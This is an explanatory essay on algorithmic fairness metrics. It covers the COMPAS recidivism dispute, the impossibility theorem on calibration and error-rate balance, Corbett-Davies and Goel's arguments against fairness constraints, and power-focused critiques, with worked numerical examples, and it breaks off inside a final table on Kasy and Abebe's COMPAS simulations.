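# The case for technical fairness research and fairness metrics

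## 2016 to 2017: the COMPAS dispute and the impossibility theorem

A fairness metric is a statistic that compares how a decision system treats different groups of people. The system might be a court's tool for predicting which defendants will reoffend, a lender's credit score, or software that sifts job applications. The groups are usually defined by a trait that discrimination law covers, such as race or sex, and are called protected groups. Researchers have proposed dozens of these metrics, starting in the 1960s and 1970s with metrics for judging educational tests. Some authors treat a metric as a fairness constraint, which a system must equalise across groups. Others treat it as a diagnostic, so a gap between groups is a reason to investigate but doesn't have to be closed.

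Critics of technical fairness research say it distracts from the question of who holds power over the people algorithms are used to judge. Much of the argument goes back to a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the dispute jump-started the literature on the subject. It also led many people to assume that mathematical formulas of some kind matter to whether an algorithm is fair, which not every scholar accepts.

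### Risk scores and three kinds of metric

A risk score is an estimate of the probability that a person has or will have some outcome, such as diabetes or a loan default. People who turn out to have the outcome are called "positives", even if the outcome is bad, and the rest are "negatives". A defendant who reoffends is therefore a positive. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are positives.

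An institution that acts on a score usually picks a cutoff and treats everyone above it as high risk. A negative who lands above the cutoff is a false positive, and a positive who lands below it is a false negative. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of negatives, and the false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of positives. The false positive rate is therefore the share of harmless people whom the system flags. It is easy to confuse with the share of flagged people who are harmless, and much of the COMPAS dispute depended on the difference.

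The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, text from 2022) reduces the dozens of metrics to three basic kinds. In the table, R is the score, A is the group, Y is the true outcome, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

| Metric | Textbook's name | Formal condition | What is equal across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Independence | R ⊥ A | The rate of favourable decisions |
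| Error rate parity | Separation | R ⊥ A, given Y | False positive and false negative rates |
| Calibration within groups | Sufficiency | Y ⊥ A, given R | How often the outcome occurs at a given score |

Calibration in the strict sense requires sufficiency and also requires the frequency of positives to match the score, so that in every group 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are positives. Scores that satisfy sufficiency can be made calibrated by relabelling them.

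The three conditions address different concerns. Demographic parity ignores the outcome. The textbook gives the example of a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The careless hires perform worse and leave their group with a bad record. Error rate parity addresses this by comparing positives with positives and negatives with negatives, which shows who is harmed by the system's mistakes. Calibration ensures that a score carries the same information whoever receives it. Models also tend to be calibrated without any deliberate effort. When Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model on census data from California, Texas and Florida to predict income, with no fairness adjustment, its scores were close to calibrated for white, Black and Asian people. A vendor who can show calibration has therefore shown something useful,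 but often something that ordinary practice would have produced anyway.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The company Northpointe sold it, and Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

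In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Its reporters obtained the scores of everyone whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, matched them to court and jail records, and counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism. (An arrest is of course not the same as a crime.) They treated any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend. These are the results for the Black and white defendants with two years of follow-up:

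| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of recidivism | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| ...of whom scored medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| ...of whom scored low | 532 | 461 |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Share of those scored medium or high who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

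Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to carry a higher-risk label. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova reanalysed the data and found that differences in age, sex, criminal record and charge explain only part of this gap. The odds of a higher-risk label for a Black non-reoffender were 2.6 times those for a white one before adjusting for these differences and 1.72 times after. Raising the cutoff for the label did not remove the gap either.

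Northpointe based its reply on the bottom row of the table. The share of high-risk defendants who reoffend is the positive predictive value, or PPV. The company argued that a fair tool has about the same PPV for each group, a condition known as predictive parity. Three outside researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, defended the tool on the closely related ground that its scores were calibrated, and the textbook describes Northpointe's rebuttal as an appeal to calibration too. Once a cutoff turns a ten-point score into a yes or no, a tool can have either calibration or predictive parity without the other, but on the Broward data COMPAS had both, at least approximately.

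ProPublica replied that Northpointe was judging the test by how well it served its customers, mainly judges, and that the test looks very different to a defendant it has wrongly classed as a future criminal. Chouldechova's paper quantifies this complaint. If a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the average difference in punishment between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. For example, if the label added a year in jail, Black defendants in the Broward data who did not reoffend would serve about eleven weeks more, on average, than white defendants who did not reoffend.

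*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica had assembled the two-year sample. Correcting it lowers the overall recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and also changes the predictive values. But the false positive and false negative rates, on which the charge of bias rested, barely change, so the correction does not resolve the dispute. Each side had measured a real property of the tool, which raised the question of whether a better tool could have satisfied both.

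### The theorem and its proof

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that in general it could not. They set out three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the members of each group who receive a score v, a fraction v are positives.
- Balance for the positive class: the average score of positives is the same in both groups.
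- Balance for the negative class: the average score of negatives is the same in both groups.

The balance conditions extend error rate parity from yes-or-no decisions to scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short. Take a group with base rate p, and let x be the average score of its negatives and y the average score of its positives. By calibration, the scores of the people at any given score level add up to the number of positives at that level. Summing over all levels, the scores in the whole group add up to the number of its positives, which makes the group's average score equal to p. That average is also a mixture of x and y, weighted by the shares of negatives and positives:

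(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

The left side is the risk the scores wrongly assign to negatives, and the right side is the risk they fail to assign to positives. Calibration makes the two sides equal within each group.

Balance requires both groups to have the same x and the same y. If y is below 1, each group's equation can be rearranged as x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If the base rates differ, y must be 1 and x must be 0, which means prediction is perfect, with every positive scored 1 and every negative scored 0. The paper plots each group's equation as a line in x and y, and the lines for two different base rates cross only at x = 0, y = 1. Calibration also makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different average scores, which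 violates demographic parity.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the theorem, which shows that scores can nearly satisfy the three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Specifically, if the conditions hold to within a relative error ε, then either the two groups' base rates differ by at most f(ε), or positives in both groups score at least 1 − f(ε) on average, where f(ε) is some quantity that shrinks to zero as ε does. Because the result describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks, a court that would accept a gap of five percentage points cannot use it to determine whether its own base rates are close enough.

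Barocas and colleagues point out that Richard Darlington, writing about educational tests in 1971, had already argued that four fairness criteria like these are incompatible except in degenerate cases. Machine learning researchers later rediscovered his work.

### A worked example

Suppose a tool gives everyone a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, and both scores are accurate in both groups. Each group has 1,000 members. A score of 0.8 counts as high risk, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B receive it.

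| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8: positives / negatives | 400 / 100 | 160 / 40 |
| Score 0.2: positives / negatives | 100 / 400 | 160 / 640 |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/680 = 5.9% |
| False negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 160/320 = 50% |
| Average score of negatives | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Average score of positives | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The tool treats a given score the same way in both groups, yet a harmless member of group A is more than three times as likely to be labeled high-risk as a harmless member of group B. This happens because the two groups are distributed differently across the scores. So many members of group B score 0.2 that half of the group's positives are among them, and the tool misses all of those. As with COMPAS, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives.

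Chouldechova, working at the same time as Kleinberg and colleagues, found an identity that shows the same thing for yes-or-no predictions:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The formula follows from counting. The share of the group that the tool correctly flags is p(1 − FNR). Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of incorrect flags for each correct one, gives the share incorrectly flagged, and dividing by the share of negatives, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate. In the example the PPV is 0.8 in both groups, so the middle factor is 0.25. Group A gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and group B gives 0.471 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.059, as in the table. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, and the tool makes some false positive errors, FPR and FNR cannot both match. Northpointe's defence and ProPublica's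 complaint were therefore linked, because given the base rates in Broward County, a tool with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates.

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem makes no assumption about how anyone arrives at the scores, and they state that it applies equally to an algorithm and to a system of human decision-makers. It applies even to a judge who never writes down a probability, because sorting defendants into "detain" and "release" creates two bins, and the actual frequency of reoffending in each bin can serve as its score. Outside the two special cases, then, any way of assessing risk is open to some reasonable charge of bias. They state that they make no recommendation about which charge should take priority. This left others free to use the theorem in arguments for reform, and critics such as Ben Green free to dispute its relevance to fairness.

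### How much the theorem limits practice

How much an impossibility result about exact equality matters depends on the size of the unavoidable gaps. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, quantify these gaps for a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated over the whole population. They show that a weighted sum of the violations of the three conditions equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the positives and its share of the negatives. In the example, the squared error is 0.16, and group A makes up 61% of the positives and 42% of the negatives, so the total is about 0.03. All of it falls on the balance conditions because the scores are calibrated.

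The original theorem is the special case where the sum is zero. The identity also shows that a more accurate score leaves less unfairness to distribute. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard fairness corrections to the COMPAS data, the methods that reduced one violation tended to increase another, and because they also made the predictions worse, the total rose. The terms can be positive or negative, so a gap against one group can cancel a gap against the other, and a small total does not guarantee that each gap is small.

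*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a lower bound on the gaps. For a calibrated score, a weighted average of the two balance gaps is at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the score's average error. In the example, the difference is 0.18 and the error is 0.32, so the bound is just under 0.06, while the gaps in the table average about 0.12. The bound is loose, so this does not mean that half of the imbalance is avoidable. The two sides of the proof's equation, (1 − p)x and p(1 − y), add up to a group's average error, so an error of 0.32 makes each side 0.16, which fixes x and y. Any calibrated scores with that error in both groups would therefore produce exactly the gaps in the table, and shrinking both gaps at once requires more accurate scores.

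An institution may still be able to reduce all the gaps to a size it would tolerate. Chouldechova found that in Broward County, keeping the PPV for Black defendants at the white level of 59% while lowering their false positive rate to the white level would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend, compared with 28% under COMPAS. Many more options become available if the predictive values can differ by a few points. For example, suppose a tool had predictive values of 64% for Black and 59% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 50% and 45%. Under the identity, with the base rates ProPublica recorded, its false positive rates would be 29.8% and 24.8%, so no gap would exceed five points. Such a tool is mathematically possible, but courts may not have good enough information on defendants to build one.

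In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues concluded that with a margin of five points, near-equality of false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV is feasible when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20. In five real datasets, covering exams, loans, diabetes and census outcomes, they found that some selection of people would meet all three conditions within a small margin for 29 of 32 combinations of outcome and group. Base rates near 50% made this easier. When predicting travel times in New York, the conditions could be met over a wide range of selection sizes, even though the rates for racial groups differed by almost 21 points. For a German exam in Ukraine with a low overall rate and an 18-point gap between rural and urban pupils, they could not be met at any selection size.

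This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the search ran on data in which the outcomes were already known. It showed that a suitable list of people existed, not that a model could pick them out in advance. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model remains an open problem, though *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a method by Hsu and colleagues that adjusts a model's output to satisfy several criteria approximately. Five points is also not a trivial margin, since it amounts to about 90 of the 1,795 Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend. Still, the results undercut the common belief that an institution must choose one metric and give up on the rest. When base rates differ moderately, the theorem rules out exact equality but leaves considerable room to keep the gaps small.

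Calibration and equal error rates can also both hold exactly if calibration is required only of the scores and equal error rates only of the decisions based on them. Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar worked out when scores that allow this exist. The textbook describes a similar, simple technique that uses different cutoffs for different groups and some randomisation. In the worked example, the institution could flag 338 of the 500 high scorers in group A, chosen at random, and in group B all 200 high scorers plus 65 of the 800 low scorers. Both groups then have a false positive rate of about 13.5% and a false negative rate of about 46%, and the scores are as accurate as before. As Chouldechova's identity implies, PPV is no longer equal. It stays at 80% in group A and falls to about 65% in group B. Some people in group B with a score of 0.2 are now labelled high-risk while some people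 in group A with a score of 0.8 are not, which anyone who thinks equal error rates are the wrong goal will find hard to accept.

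## 2017 to 2023: Corbett-Davies and Goel against fairness constraints

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, who began this work together at Stanford University, think equal error rates are the wrong goal. In three papers between 2017 and 2023, written with different colleagues, they argued that making a system satisfy popular fairness metrics often harms the groups the metrics are meant to protect. They want institutions to do more technical work: estimate risk more accurately, check whether a score means the same thing for everyone, choose better what to predict, and calculate whom each policy would affect and how.

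### What a constraint costs

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, treated fairness as a constrained optimisation problem. The benefit of a court's rule for detaining defendants before trial is the violent crime it prevents, and its harm is the number of people it locks up. Let c be the harm of one detention, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining a defendant who has probability p of committing a violent crime gives an average net benefit of p − c, so the best rule detains everyone whose risk exceeds c and nobody else.

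They proved that a fairness constraint changes this rule. Under demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the best rule still detains people above a risk threshold, but the threshold generally differs by race. A third constraint, conditional statistical parity, requires equal detention rates across races among defendants who share some "legitimate" risk factor, and its thresholds vary with that factor too. A constrained court will therefore usually release some defendants of one race while detaining equally risky defendants of another.

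The theorem guarantees that a fairness constraint cannot improve the outcome being maximised, but only data can show how much worse the constraint makes it, if at all. Corbett-Davies, Goel and their colleagues used ProPublica's Broward County records and kept 3,377 Black and white defendants with two years of follow-up, counting only arrests for violent crime. They trained their own risk model on everything in the records except race. For each constraint, they found the thresholds that prevented the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, the share whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk. The results are averages over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

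| Constraint | Share of detainees whom the unconstrained rule would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

If a court detains 300 of every 1,000 defendants, demographic parity would require it to jail about 51 lower-risk people and release 51 higher-risk people instead. The unconstrained rule also has a drawback, because it detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those with no later arrest for violence, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

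The figures depend on counting every detention equally and ignoring long-term effects, and the last row also depends on treating prior convictions as the only legitimate factor. Corbett-Davies and colleagues said it was unclear which policy was best, but noted that race-specific thresholds would probably face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply under the Equal Protection Clause. A court could reduce the harm while keeping a single threshold by gathering better data, raising the threshold for everyone, or replacing jail with supervision.

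### Infra-marginality

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that a single threshold produces such different error rates across groups because an error rate depends on the whole distribution of risk in a group. Suppose a court knows everyone's risk exactly and detains anyone above 25%, and each group has 1,000 members.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
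| Risk levels | 500 people at 10%, 500 at 30% | 800 people at 10%, 200 at 60% |
| Base rate | 20% | 20% |
| Detained | 500 | 200 |
| False positive rate | 350/800 = 44% | 80/800 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 50/200 = 25% | 80/200 = 40% |

The court has perfect information and applies the same standard to both groups, which have the same base rate, yet harmless members of group A are over four times as likely to go to jail as harmless members of group B. Many people in group A have a risk just above the threshold, whereas most of the people detained from group B are dangerous. Raising group B's false positive rate to match group A's would mean detaining 300 people whose risk is only 10%.

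A court that discriminates by holding one group to a harsher standard sets a different threshold for that group. Error rates also average over people far from the threshold, so a gap between groups may reflect a double standard or only a difference in how risk is distributed within each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, the margin being the threshold. The impossibility theorem applies only when base rates differ, but this problem usually remains when they are equal.

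In Broward County, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If 25% is the right risk threshold for detention, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is to detain white defendants above 17% and Black defendants above 31%. (Corbett-Davies and Goel swap the two figures, but their complaint that white defendants would face too strict a standard makes sense only this way round.) They argue that this harms both groups. Some white defendants are jailed needlessly, and Black communities bear much of the harm from releasing riskier Black defendants, because most victims of violent crime know the offender. They allow that detaining a Black defendant may do more social harm than detaining a white one, which could justify separate thresholds.

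In 2016, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and two colleagues argued that requiring equal error rates pushes designers to collect better information about the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that a designer could instead equalize the rates by discarding information. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, which is 0.5 for guessing. Their model scored 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white ones, so poor information did not explain the gap in false positive rates. They then lumped high-risk and low-risk Black defendants together and gave them all the average score. By the time the false positive rates were equal, the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57.

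A false positive rate can also fall while a group's situation gets worse. In the example above, suppose police arrest another 200 members of group A for minor drug offences, and the court releases them all because none is a violent risk. The group's false positive rate drops from 44% to 35% because the denominator now includes 200 more harmless defendants. For such reasons Corbett-Davies and Goel called the popular metrics "ill-suited either as diagnostics or as design constraints", a harsher judgement than that of researchers who would keep them as diagnostics.

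The argument is weakest where it assumes that the court knows the true risk. Courts have records of arrests, and heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods can make Black defendants look riskier than white defendants who behave the same way. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle in the field. They recommend predicting violent offences, since the racial make-up of arrests for violence roughly matches what victims report, while drug arrests are much less reliable. Equalising error rates would not correct label bias, because the errors are measured against the same faulty records.

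### Blind scores and calibrated scores

Another common safeguard is to withhold the protected trait from the model. In many jurisdictions women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. In the 2018 paper's Broward data, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, and men with the same score more than 60% of the time (about 55% and 65% in the 2023 version). Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a judge who uses one cutoff for everyone holds women to a stricter standard. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and in 2016 its Supreme Court accepted the practice because it made the scores more accurate.

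Requiring calibration would rule out the sex-blind score, but Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a calibrated score can still be used to discriminate. Their example is redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A bank wants to turn away Black applicants. Black and white people in the same ZIP code default at similar rates, but Black applicants tend to live in ZIP codes where defaults are common. The bank therefore scores everyone by ZIP code alone, ignoring income and credit history. The scores are calibrated, because Black and white applicants with the same score default at similar rates. Yet the bank can use them to reject nearly all Black applicants, including those a fuller check would have approved.

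In the 2017 paper's courtroom example, Black and white defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20%, and the court detains anyone whose risk score is above 30%. An official who wants to free every white defendant uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but the court detains only Black defendants. An auditor who saw only the scores and outcomes could not distinguish this scheme from a model built in good faith with poor data, and would have to examine what information the official left out.

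### Policies that everyone would reject

In the journal version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) granted that researchers had become more aware of these limits. Policymakers still turned to the metrics. An Idaho bill of 2019, which never passed, would have required equal error rates in pretrial tools. The paper divided definitions of fairness into two families. The first, which includes demographic parity and equal error rates, limits the effect of decisions on disparities. The second limits the effect of protected traits on decisions, either by hiding the trait or by trying to remove its indirect influence, such as its influence through schooling.

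Corbett-Davies and colleagues first consider diabetes screening, where patients do not compete for places and each wants a test only if it is worth the trouble. Using survey data on about 15,000 American adults, they estimated risk from age, body mass index and race. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have the disease. Screening everyone with a risk above 1.5%, as medical researchers have suggested, would mean testing 81% of Asian and 69% of white people. To test 75% of each group, a clinic would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients would miss a test they need, some white patients would have one they don't need, and nobody would gain. Leaving race out of the model causes similar harm, because a nominal threshold of 1.5% then works like 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients. Corbett-Davies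 and colleagues accept that race-blind medicine may still be justified if race-specific scores encourage false beliefs about inherent differences.

College admissions are harder because places are limited and people disagree about what matters. The paper borrows a concept from economics, calling a policy *strongly Pareto dominated* if there is another feasible policy that everyone in the debate would prefer, however they weigh the competing aims. It simulates a million applicants for 250,000 places and assumes that every member of the admissions committee wants both a better-prepared class and more students from a disadvantaged group. It tests five causal definitions of fairness. One of them, counterfactual equalised odds, requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and again among those who would not. Under all five, every permitted policy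 was strongly Pareto dominated, so the college could have admitted a class that was both more diverse and better prepared by dropping the constraint.

A general theorem supports the simulation for some of these definitions. With two groups, an efficient policy sets two admission thresholds, but the number of places is fixed, so choosing one threshold determines the other. Counterfactual equalised odds adds two more conditions, and a single free choice could satisfy both only by coincidence. Demographic parity and equal false positive rates each add only one condition, so an efficient policy can sometimes satisfy either. The theorem therefore does not cover two of the most widely used metrics, although the paper's abstract criticises both families of definitions in general terms. The result also assumes that the committee cares only about preparation and diversity. Someone who believes that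 equally promising applicants deserve equal chances, whatever their race, could accept a loss in both.

The strangest result is that path-specific fairness can require a college to admit by lottery. This definition requires that changing an applicant's race would not alter the decision through some chosen route, such as the effect of race on schooling and so on test scores. The kind of applicant with the best chance of admission must therefore have the same chance as the average of the people this applicant might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone in it has the maximum. If a change of race could have led to any test score at all, then everyone in the other group has the same chance, and repeating the argument extends it to all applicants. If the college also considers age, which race does not affect, it may admit on age but still not on test scores.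 The result does not hold if changing race would shift every score by the same fixed amount, but the authors think real effects are more varied than that.

### Choosing policies by their consequences

Corbett-Davies and colleagues want institutions to predict what each policy would do and then argue openly about which results they prefer. They compare this to making law, and point to surveys that asked Americans how an algorithm should balance competing aims when it distributes public benefits. The technical work is to estimate risk as accurately as possible, test whether scores are calibrated for each group, choose an outcome that reflects the real goal, and collect suitable data. A risk estimate does not settle the decision, because a court that knows a defendant has a 20% chance of committing a violent crime must still choose between jail, supervision and release.

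Their main case is a hospital programme for patients with complex needs, with room for about 1,000 of nearly 50,000 patients. The data are synthetic but closely follow real records. When the authors enrolled the patients most likely to have high medical costs, 758 of those enrolled did have high costs and 205 were Black. When they equalised false negative rates, the numbers fell to 747 and 113. Black patients in the data had high costs more often, so the unconstrained rule missed a smaller share of them, and equalising meant raising the bar for Black patients. Among women aged 25 to 34 the pattern was reversed, and the same constraint enrolled more Black patients. The authors respond that many other policies would do so too, and that equal error rates give no reason to prefer one of them. (They also warn that cost is a poor measure of medical need.)

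Corbett-Davies and Goel's preferred policy changed over the years. In 2018 they recommended treating equally risky people alike as a starting point, usually with one threshold. In their 2023 admissions example, efficient policies may use a different threshold for each group, although the Supreme Court had by then barred colleges from explicitly considering race. Their approach is also laborious, as they admit. Someone has to work out the consequences of each policy case by case, whereas software can check a metric automatically in any setting.

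### Whether unequal error rates matter morally

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) argues that error rates matter to fairness but need not be equal across groups. She argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, while fairness concerns how to treat people. She favours comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. In her view, a difference in this ratio is not itself unfair, but it is a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool compounds an earlier injustice. In the example with groups A and B, the ratios are 7 to 1 and 1 to 1. The suspicion would be mistaken there, but only because the example stipulates perfect information, which real courts lack. Hellman's main remedy is also close to Corbett-Davies and Goel's. She would improve accuracy, if necessary by letting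 the model use race to learn which facts predict reoffending in which group.

The philosopher Brian Hedden took the opposite side in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Hedden imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm that predicts each toss from the label alone. The algorithm is clearly fair to the people in both rooms, yet if the rooms contain different mixtures of coins, it can violate every standard criterion except calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that none of the criteria it can violate is necessary for fairness. This refutes the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair, which Hellman does not make. It leaves open how often unequal error rates are a sign of unfairness when the true probabilities are unknown.

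Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan come closer to Hellman in the fourth chapter of their textbook. They concede that error rate parity is hard to derive from any moral theory, but they think the intuition behind it has some force. Unequal error rates can show that one group bears more of the burden of a decision-maker's uncertainty, which the decision-maker can often reduce by spending more on information. Corbett-Davies and Goel's Broward results show that this explanation needs checking, because the model there was about equally accurate for both groups.

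In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested how people judge such cases. They described a cancer-prediction system for two unnamed races and varied how accurate a model trained on each race alone would be and how much training data each race had. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems on a seven-point scale. One was as accurate for both races as the better separate model, one had the average of the two models' accuracies for both races, and one kept the original gap. Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, the system that kept the gap got the highest average rating. Its lead was clearest when the race with the less accurate model had more training data, so that a shortage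 of data could not explain the gap.

This is limited support for the infra-marginality argument. Of 380 people who began the survey, the researchers kept 85, mostly young and technically trained, and the lead over the system with equally high accuracy was often not statistically significant. The researchers also asked about overall accuracy, without mentioning thresholds or false positives. The ratings fit the consequentialist view no better than parity. When separate models were 95% accurate for one race and 85% accurate for the other, raising both to 95% would help one race without harming the other, yet participants tended to rate keeping the gap as fairer. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the original figures as a reference point for judging the final systems.

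## 2018 to 2023: the critique from power and the replies

Corbett-Davies and Goel want an institution to compare its policies and choose the one with the best consequences. Power-focused critics ask why that institution gets to choose. They argue that people should examine who controls a system and who gains from it before they examine its statistics. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveyed 58 critiques of technical fairness work and defined power broadly, as the ability to direct how other people live. Under this definition, an institution can exercise power just by classifying people.

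### Whether to build the system at all

Powles and Nissenbaum (2018), in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that academics and companies had seized on fairness because they could put it in mathematical form. They argued that treating bias as a computational problem hides its social causes, and that fixing it can backfire. If a facial recognition system works poorly on women of colour, for example, its designers can add more of these women's faces to the training data, but Powles and Nissenbaum thought this only gets designers to improve a tool of surveillance. They also argued that nobody was asking whether the system should exist or who should decide. They wanted accountability bodies outside the companies, open to citizens, and a standing option to shut down automated systems that do serious social harm.

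Weinberg reports a historical case, from research by Ochigame, that supports the critics' claim that work on bias diverts attention. American civil rights and feminist activists once attacked insurers for setting prices by risk group. The industry replied that fairness was a complex technical matter, and the debate shifted from whether insurers should sort people by risk to whether their predictions were accurate.

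Kalluri (2020), in *Don’t ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair*, made a related complaint that AI researchers mostly work on giving decision-makers accurate information. They do little for the people the data describe, Kalluri argues, who need ways to investigate, contest, influence or even dismantle a system. According to the summary published in Nature, "fair" and "good" are "infinitely spacious words" that can fit any AI system, so Kalluri proposes asking how a system shifts power. On this view, a risk score with equal error rates still serves the court.

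### Looking at one decision

Ben Green objects to the scope of the analysis. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) calls work that examines a single decision in isolation from the conditions around it "formal algorithmic fairness". He compares it to a college that judges every applicant by the same standard of grades and test scores. By treating like cases alike, the college passes on whatever inequality the schools produced.

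His best argument concerns a tool that makes no mistakes. A perfect predictor of reoffending would satisfy calibration and error rate parity together, and it would still send a larger share of Black defendants to jail. Green attributes their higher rate of reoffending to segregation, underfunded schools and other discrimination, so the tool would punish Black communities for conditions that others imposed on them. More accurate data would not help, because the data are already right. (Demographic parity would register the difference in detention rates, which Green does not discuss, but it would not reveal the cause.)

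Green proposes "substantive algorithmic fairness", which has three steps. A reformer first finds out whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. The reformer then looks for reforms that would weaken the hierarchy or lower the stakes of the decision, and considers whether an algorithm could help only after that. For pretrial justice, this leads to proposals to abolish or sharply reduce detention, support high-risk defendants instead of jailing them, and spend on education and housing. Software might help by clearing old criminal records.

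Green still thinks formal methods are appropriate when a disparity does not reflect a hierarchy and the decision does not worsen one. He also credits statistical studies with helping the campaign against police stop-and-frisk searches, and one of the studies he cites is by Sharad Goel.

### Inequality that the metrics accept

The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe point out in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) that most fairness definitions compare people of equal "merit", where merit means whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as productivity. An employer who could predict productivity perfectly and hired purely for profit would automatically satisfy predictive parity. Demographic parity ignores merit, so this objection does not apply to it.

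*Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* (Kasy, 2024) gives the example of a company whose algorithm passes over two Black employees for promotion because it predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives. If those predictions help the company profit, an economist using the standard definition of bias would find none.

Kasy and Abebe name three limits of fairness metrics. The first is that the metrics legitimise inequality based on merit. To put numbers on one of their examples, suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 80 of 100 in group B would be productive. An employer who cannot tell them apart hires all 200, because the average applicant in either group is worth the wage. Hires from group A do worse on average, which violates predictive parity. The employer then learns to identify the productive applicants and hires only those 140, which satisfies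 predictive parity but leaves the other 60 without jobs.

The metrics also don't measure effects outside the algorithm. If one group starts out poorer, a subsidy for hiring its members may violate predictive parity while narrowing the income gap, and abolishing the subsidy would then restore parity and widen the gap. Finally, comparisons between groups miss inequality within them. An employer whose hires from one group perform worse can equalise average performance by turning away that group's less productive members, even if hiring them was profitable.

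Kasy and Abebe tested the argument on the COMPAS data. They estimated how a defendant's score affects time in jail, then simulated two alternatives to the actual scores. The spread in the last column is the range covering the middle half of all defendants.

| Scenario | Reoffending among those scored above 4 (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Spread of jail time |
|---|---|---|---|
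| Scores lowered by 1 for Black and raised by 1 for white defendants | 67% / 55% | 49 / 37 | 24 days |
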